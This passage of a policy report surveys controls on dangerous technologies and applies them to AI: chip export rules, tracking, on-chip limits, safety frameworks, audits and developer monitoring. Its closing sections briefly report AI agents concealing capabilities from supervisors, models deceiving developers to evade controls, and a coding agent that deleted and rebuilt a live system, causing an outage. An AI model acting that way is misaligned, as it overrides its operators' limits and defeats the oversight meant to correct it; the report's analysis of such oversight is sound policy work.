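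The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

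Inspectors might not have found it sooner, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a pathogen, and a laboratory can destroy a small stock before they arrive and regrow it afterwards. Negotiators spent over six years on an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

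That objection has some merit, but the Soviet programme had large production plants and a huge staff. Inspectors with a right to visit suspicious sites would at least have made it much harder to hide for so long.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American spy agencies did not want foreign governments and criminals to have strong encryption, so until 1996 the law treated it as a munition, and exporters needed a licence. The government readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually no more than 40 bits.

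Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many values.

The government could license products that companies shipped abroad, but it had little hope of stopping people from sending a file overseas. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. The breach was easy to detect because anyone could see the program on foreign computers, but nobody could reverse it.

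Inside the United States, the government tried to keep access to encrypted calls without banning encryption. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government split in two and gave to separate agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and use them to unlock the key for a particular call. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could fake the data the police needed and still make an encrypted call, because the chip protected that data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values.

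The flaw embarrassed the government, but the chip was already unpopular. Few people wanted a phone that the authorities held a key to, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. The government quietly dropped the scheme.

Export controls on encryption lasted a little longer. Online shops and banks needed security, American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and courts began to treat computer code as speech. In 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption after a single review.

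The controls probably delayed strong encryption, because some companies sold the weak version everywhere rather than maintain two. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### Synthetic DNA

A laboratory can now email a gene's sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes the DNA and posts it back. This speeds up work on vaccines and cancer treatments, but a company might unknowingly make part of a dangerous virus. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, at more than $10 per letter. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

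Most large DNA providers screen their orders. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that companies like his use software to compare each order with known sequences from pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match is often innocent, since vaccine researchers regularly order viral genes.

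Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common screening protocol. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that these members account for 80% of global DNA synthesis. But *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that there is no agreed way to verify whether a provider screens effectively, so a firm that spends money on screening may lose customers to one that only claims to screen.

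Screening can also expose sensitive information. An order may be a trade secret that the customer does not want an outside screener to see, and a detailed list of dangerous sequences could help someone who wanted to misuse them. SecureDNA, the free system that Baum and colleagues built, uses cryptography to hide both the orders and the list.

The provider's computer splits the ordered DNA sequence into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The database holds only hashes of dangerous pieces, so it can find matches without receiving any DNA sequences.

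Ordinary hashes would not be safe enough, because a snoop could hash every likely piece and check which codes matched. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key that neither the provider nor the database has. The provider disguises each piece with a random number, which keeps it hidden from the separate key servers that apply the key. The provider then removes the disguise. This works because the order of the steps does not matter, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5 and then by 3.

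The key is split into shares. In Baum and colleagues' example design, any three of five servers can use the key together, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the system next changed the shares. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and gives the provider a signed record that the order was screened.

Baum and colleagues tested the screening system SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China. It denied about 0.41% of the genes, each closely related to a listed hazard. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. This is good evidence that screening can be cheap and raise few false alarms. It is much weaker evidence of how many dangerous orders the system would miss, because the test used a sample of ordinary commercial orders.

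The list of hazards is designed so that nobody can read all of it, which makes it harder to misuse but also harder to challenge. A scientist whose order matches a secret entry cannot easily find out whether the entry is sensible. This fits badly with the principle that people should be able to know the rules that bind them.

Governments have moved slowly. In the United States, a 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from providers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main duties:

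- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards institute has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.

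Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

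Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. It asks providers to verify every customer's identity and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In August 2026, The Straits Times reported that ministers were considering a law (*Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*). A European Union proposal would require every seller to screen, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to be adopted in 2027.

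Many companies want to be regulated. A law would help those that screen by imposing the same costs on rivals that do not, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench large firms. Free tools reduce that danger, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three that small companies can use.

AI makes dangerous sequences harder to detect, because it helps scientists design sequences that look less like anything in nature, and most screening checks for resemblance to known threats. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of DNA providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Even then, some providers would not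 screen, so this would fall well short of the near-perfect interception that Bostrom thinks some weapons would require.

### Did the controls work?

Kennedy forecast 25 nuclear powers and there are nine, but his prediction might have proved too high even without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many countries that could have built a bomb never seriously tried, and Japan and West Germany had an American promise to defend them.

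Individual cases are better evidence. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a nuclear weapons programme. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut one down after a Taiwanese scientist told American intelligence about it. Control clearly changed the outcome in both cases, although it depended at least as much on the influence of a powerful ally as on inspectors.

Containment can look more successful than it is. In 1985 the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, despite being one of its main sponsors, yet the treaty would have seemed successful to anyone who judged it by the number of biological wars.

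The record is even less informative for synthetic DNA. No publicly known attack has used a virus built from it in the 24 years since scientists first made one. If such attacks happened at random, once every eight years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 years. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the record is too short to distinguish one attack every twenty years from one every thousand. It also doesn't show that screening prevented attacks, because there were no known attacks before screening either. Tests with simulated dangerous orders can reveal screening failures without waiting for a disaster.

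### What made control possible, and does AI have it?

Four conditions account for much of the difference between the cases.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Encryption | Synthetic DNA | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Yes | No | No | Partly | Chips, but not copied weights |
| Visible plants | Usually | Rarely | No | Partly | For the largest training runs |
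| Few suppliers | Yes | No | No | Fairly few | For now |
| States that want control | Mostly | Most, but not the Soviet Union | The US government, against its own industry | Increasingly | Divided |

AI looks most like nuclear technology before a model is trained, because the best chips come from very few companies and a data centre with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide. Once a developer publishes the weights, AI looks much more like Zimmermann's program, which anyone could copy and no government could recall, though a large model still needs expensive hardware to run.

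A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check both the customer and the request, as a DNA provider can. Its task is harder, though, because software can compare a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences. A criminal who wants to find the weak points in a piece of software may word the request exactly as the engineer who has to fix them would.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how willing states are to accept controls. The superpowers agreed that other countries should not have the bomb, even while they built thousands themselves. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, which the treaty promised to help them with. Governments want advanced AI for their economies as well as their armies, so an "IAEA for AI" would have to offer them much more than safety. The Clipper chip's failure is a warning, because ordinary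 customers had good reasons to want encryption that the government could not open.

AI also becomes harder to control over time. Enriching uranium is still slow and difficult eighty years after the first bomb, so inspectors can still look for signs of it. But training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips every year, as Barnett warns, so a limit based on scarce chips has to tighten constantly to keep the same model out of reach.

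## Can the chips behind advanced AI be tracked and limited?

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence who can build and run advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for it in 2024, arguing that governments can count and withhold chips but not data or algorithms.

The chips behind advanced AI are easier to track and limit because so few companies make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware. According to the review, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the most advanced chip-making in 2023, and its only rivals were Samsung and Intel. This makes chip-making a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that anyone who controls them also controls the later steps.

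Regulators measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing the run in that time requires about 29,000 chips. With a tenth as many chips, the run would take almost three years, and the model would probably be out of date before it was finished.

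### Licences, registers and customer checks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and names the product, the buyer and the destination. BIS can approve or refuse the sale.

The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but about the same arithmetic speed as the restricted models. BIS rewrote the rules a year later to cover these chips.

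A chip registry would record where a chip goes after it reaches the destination on its licence. Each chip would have a unique number, and its owners would report every sale or move until the chip was destroyed, much as a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of its plutonium. An inspector who found 7,500 chips in a data centre registered for 8,000 would know to ask about the other 500. Malaysia is taking a step in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

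Reporting rules apply to the training run instead of the chip. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so the developer must also assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to train it. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As Ansari points out, both systems relied on developers' own figures, which neither government could check independently.

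Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could supply some of that evidence. For billing, they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Under a know-your-customer rule, they would also have to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The 10^26 FLOP run above would take about 70 million chip-hours, so a warning at one tenth would come after 7 million. The provider could then ask questions, tell a regulator or suspend the account.

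Providers can also use software to guess what a customer is doing from the customer's power and network use. In one test, such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But if it wrongly flagged 5% of other work, a provider with 10,000 ordinary jobs would get 500 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works on customers who are trying to hide their training.

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in other countries, so restricting shipments to China alone does not stop them from using the chips. A United States rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 combines licensing with customer checks. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries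 under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule counts the combined computing power of data centres that share work over a network.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. BIS has set the limit far below what a frontier developer would need today, which leaves a margin in case training becomes more efficient.

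Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping anything. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of what it sold, how much and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the licence requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for approved companies.

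### How many chips get through?

A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China or gone missing by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips provide it.

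Smugglers try not to be noticed, so the real number of smuggled chips is probably higher. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at roughly a third of China's computing power for AI. If someone could gather that much hardware in one place, it would be enough for 22 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

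Customs records also suggest smuggling. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Countries often classify the same goods differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but it is evidence that does not depend on smugglers being caught.

Just the cases of chip diversion that Epoch AI could document amount to about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. Nvidia, whose sales depend on how strict the controls are, has called the diversion "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing power that China already has, but the estimates do not support this claim.

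The chips may also leave traces in the models. Before training begins, a computer fills the model with random-looking numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that produces them. Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* reports that the researcher Will Depue found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware. The evidence is promising, but it comes from one researcher and cannot show whether a company smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

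Besides smuggling, licensed sales can also weaken controls. The Trump administration allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one generation older than Blackwell, on a case-by-case basis. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that this helped Chinese companies make up their chip shortage in the short term without slowing China's effort to build its own chips. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s to China under these licences.

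### Finding a chip after it is sold

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American officials hid tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert. A hidden tracker can help with one investigation, but officials could not use this method to keep track of millions of chips for years.

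The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted computer, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from the landmark.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the landmark sent its message, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within about 100 km. It is usually much closer, because cables are rarely straight and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply proves little about the chip's location, since a busy network can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

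The accuracy needed depends on the distance to the border. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province. A chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore within 15 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in Hainan or mainland China. In Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, a chip would have to respond to a local landmark in less than 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location in China.

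*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that software could verify the location of chips fairly cheaply in the near future. According to Ansari, IAPS researchers estimated that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is less precise than GPS but harder to deceive. It still depends on keeping the chip's key secret, so Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. They identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

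Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this "ping" method with on-site, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a device. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Only pings and on-site inspections met all four of CSET's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

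A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations. He would keep inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. A chip might stop replying because it is broken, switched off or in a secure building with no internet connection. If an authority tracked a million chips and 2% were out of service on a given day, it would have 20,000 unresponsive chips to explain.

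The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make exporters track the advanced chips they send abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft lets exporters use inspections, company attestations or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about it.

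The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. This version would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough, so the law's value may depend on which products the Commerce Department accepts.

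Nvidia has acted before Congress. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Fleet Intelligence probably covers no more than a few per cent of these. Most of the chips already smuggled are unlikely to be among those it covers.

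### Controls inside the chip

Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. Engineers have proposed adding hardware that could prove how a customer used a chip, count the computations it performs, or stop it from running.

The H100 already has a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed record of the software it has run. In principle, a developer could use this record to prove to a regulator that it had tested a model for safety or stayed below a compute limit, without handing over the model. But the versions Ansari reviewed cannot cover work shared among several chips, so they cannot verify a run that uses 29,000.

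A compute meter would count the chip's operations. The H100 has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could alter the total. A more secure design puts a second processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world. This processor would record the chip's work, and would erase its own secret keys if anyone opened the case.

The most powerful proposals would make a chip stop or slow down unless it regularly received a new digital licence. Under one scheme, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. Another would scatter 10,000 switches across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small switches could also hold the circuits needed to protect them from attack.

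These devices don't need to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors put seals on equipment so they can tell if somebody has opened it, and a chip could similarly be built to show signs of tampering. An owner might alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering tens of thousands without leaving evidence would be much harder.

Ansari rates the measures by how close they are to working.

| Measure | What it records, and who sees it | What can follow | Readiness |
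|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Product, buyer and destination; BIS | Refusal or prosecution | In use |
| Report of a training run | The developer's own compute figures; a regulator | Safety duties | In use |
| Cloud billing records | Chips used and hours; the cloud company | Questions or suspension | In use |
| Customer check | Identity, owners and purpose; the cloud company | Refusal or a report to officials | Near-term |
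| Chip registry | Serial number, owner and site; a regulator | Inspection | Near-term |
| Location check by software | Greatest possible distance from a landmark; the chip company or a regulator | Investigation | Near-term |
| On-chip proof, meter or licence | Work done or permission held; whoever checks the signatures | Penalties, or a slower chip | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training by several governments | Each government's signature; all of them | Training cannot start | Speculative |

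These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, but they suggest that the strongest controls are the least developed, including those that a treaty between rival states would need most. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. If chip companies started in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

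Rapid growth in chip sales could shorten the second stage. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continued, chips from the latest two years would provide about 84% of all the AI computing power ever sold. A rule for new chips could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power within two years, though it would miss many older chips.

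### What chip controls cannot reach

Better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed limit. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 10^24 in four years. A regulator could lower the threshold, but the lower threshold would start to cover many universities and ordinary businesses. Thresholds are easier to defend as a way to buy time. New abilities usually appear first in the largest runs, so a high threshold can give a government early notice of them, even if it cannot stop them from spreading later.

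Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more computing power on each question, for example to work through a longer chain of reasoning or to try many solutions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that this might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do something that would otherwise require one trained with 10^26. The European threshold and the revoked American one do not include computing power used after training.

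*Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to govern models while they are running, such as monitoring and access controls. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but a regulator could not necessarily rely on them. They work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself. A second researcher independently rated seven of the 20 for readiness and agreed with Ansari on five. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users much more than counting the chips in a training run.

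The chips used to train a model do not all have to be in one building, either. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the approach can keep up with the largest data centres. If it can, each computing provider will see only part of a training run, and regulators will need providers to share information about their customers. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling computing networks in general. His argument goes too far while frontier training still depends on enormous clusters, but it may become fair if training no longer needs them.

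Once a developer has published a model's weights, controls on training come too late to contain that model. A shortage of chips still limits how many copies someone can run and how fast those copies work, which matters more for running a large hacking campaign than for getting a single dangerous answer.

Chip controls also depend on there being few chip-makers. China is investing heavily in its own industry, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls can fail if they are too lenient, because buyers get around them, or too severe, because they push the rival country to develop its own chips sooner.

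### What chip records could reveal

Although a register of chips seems less intrusive than a register of people, it would show how much computing power each laboratory, company and government department has, which rivals and foreign spies would like to know. Sastry and colleagues warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse such a register. For example, a government that knew which companies had large clusters could pressure a critic by threatening its chip supply.

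More useful records also tend to be more intrusive. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little on its own. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. The essay's 2025 claim that tracking was not feasible at scale now looks too pessimistic, given CSET's findings and Nvidia's software, but its point about location was sound. To deal with rented chips, the United States has had to ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns them.

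A narrower system would collect only what it needed. A ping gives a chip's maximum distance without revealing its exact address or what the customer is doing. Under the Egan and Heim proposal, a cloud provider would count hours without reading any code. Fleet Intelligence goes further, collecting each chip's power use, temperature and configuration, as well as network delays, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). Power use can reveal when a customer is training a large model, and an inspector does not need to know that to find out which country a chip is in.

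Critics also fear that a tracking system would become a remote off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the sentence it quotes says only that the bill must not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that impairs a chip, such as a kill switch. It does not stop a company from adding one or Congress from requiring one later. Foster already plans to propose such a requirement, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect.

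An off-switch under American control would threaten other countries' independence. The IAEA, by contrast, can inspect reactors but cannot shut them down remotely. Some designers would therefore require several governments to approve each licence, so that none could disable another's chips alone. Nobody has worked out in detail which governments these would be or what would happen if one refused to respond. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the more immediate question of whether foreign customers will keep trusting American technology if it comes with built-in controls.

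In the United States, the executive branch already holds most of the power over chips. BIS wrote the November rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect the day BIS published it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. It already regulates remote access, but its legal basis may need strengthening. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate such access. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, making it harder for a future president to loosen them.

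## How can outsiders see what AI developers and their systems are doing?

A register of chips can show that a company has enough computing power to train a frontier model (one about as capable as the best that exist), but not whether the model would help a user break into a bank or whether the company's AI agents recently did something nobody asked for. Most of the evidence on such questions comes from inside the developer, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what the law makes it report, what visitors find and what employees reveal.

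### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. California was the first American state to require these documents. Its law, SB 53, is a milder successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* explains that the framework must cover how the developer governs itself, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. Before releasing a new or modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments. New York's law and parts of the EU AI Act require similar disclosures.

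The developer can distort all of this, because it chooses the tests and writes up the results. It may also black out passages to protect trade secrets or security. If its framework commits it to act once a model gives "substantial" help to a weapon-maker, the developer decides what counts as substantial. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports growing concern among safety researchers that developers have quietly raised the thresholds at which they must act and have released models without publishing evaluations.

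Companies can also exaggerate the danger of their models, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which may please investors. Bollinger and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network marketed as being only for AI agents. Later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of its accounts. Bollinger and colleagues would therefore treat a company's safety report like a statement from any other interested party, even when it is accurate.

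Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement with them. The result depends heavily on the choice of principles, but the analysis also raises the fair question of whether disclosure is enough when the risk is a catastrophe.

### Incident reports

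Under SB 53, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Illinois allows 72 hours in ordinary cases.

The developer decides whether an event qualifies as an incident under California's narrow definition. Most incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent breaking into a company's servers without hurting anyone may not qualify.

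The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents and has less to report than a careful rival. The public can report incidents to the Office as well, which helps when a victim notices something the developer missed. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, so Californians will not see them, but officials will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

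### Auditors and evaluators

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

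Auditors have reasons to be lenient towards clients that choose and pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and barring them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI auditing is much less mature than financial auditing. Even an honest auditor may have little to report if the developer has faithfully followed its own weak framework.

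An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, and could watch a model during training or while only staff are using it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

The American nuclear regulator has long done something similar by stationing resident inspectors at power plants. They work for the government, have a legal right of access, and leave a site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to its staff. An evaluator who relies on a company's promise could lose access after a critical report. Bollinger and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models before release, also depends on goodwill for access, and that such closeness to industry can weaken the desire for tougher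 enforcement.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities or their managers of a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, according to BillTrack50. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar protection and confidential reporting channels in Illinois.

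California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed AI agents behaving strangely would have to rely on older, more general laws.

Companies can also use exit agreements to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. Whistleblowers can mislead, because they may have a grievance or know only part of the story. Officials therefore need to be able to obtain documents to check a tip.

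### Developers' own monitoring

The logs that a developer keeps of a model running on its own servers are the richest source of information. Software can flag signs of misuse in these logs, and staff can then review the worst cases. AI agents leave more to examine because they also run commands, open files and contact other computers. Some write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of trouble.

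A malicious user can disguise a request. An agent may also give its supervisors a plausible account of its work while doing something else, which Bollinger and colleagues call "capability concealment". They add that people supervise agents less carefully as they prove useful. In one of their examples, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

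The company also decides how long to keep its logs, how many people review them and whom to tell. Outsiders usually see only the cases it chooses to publish.

### Three state laws

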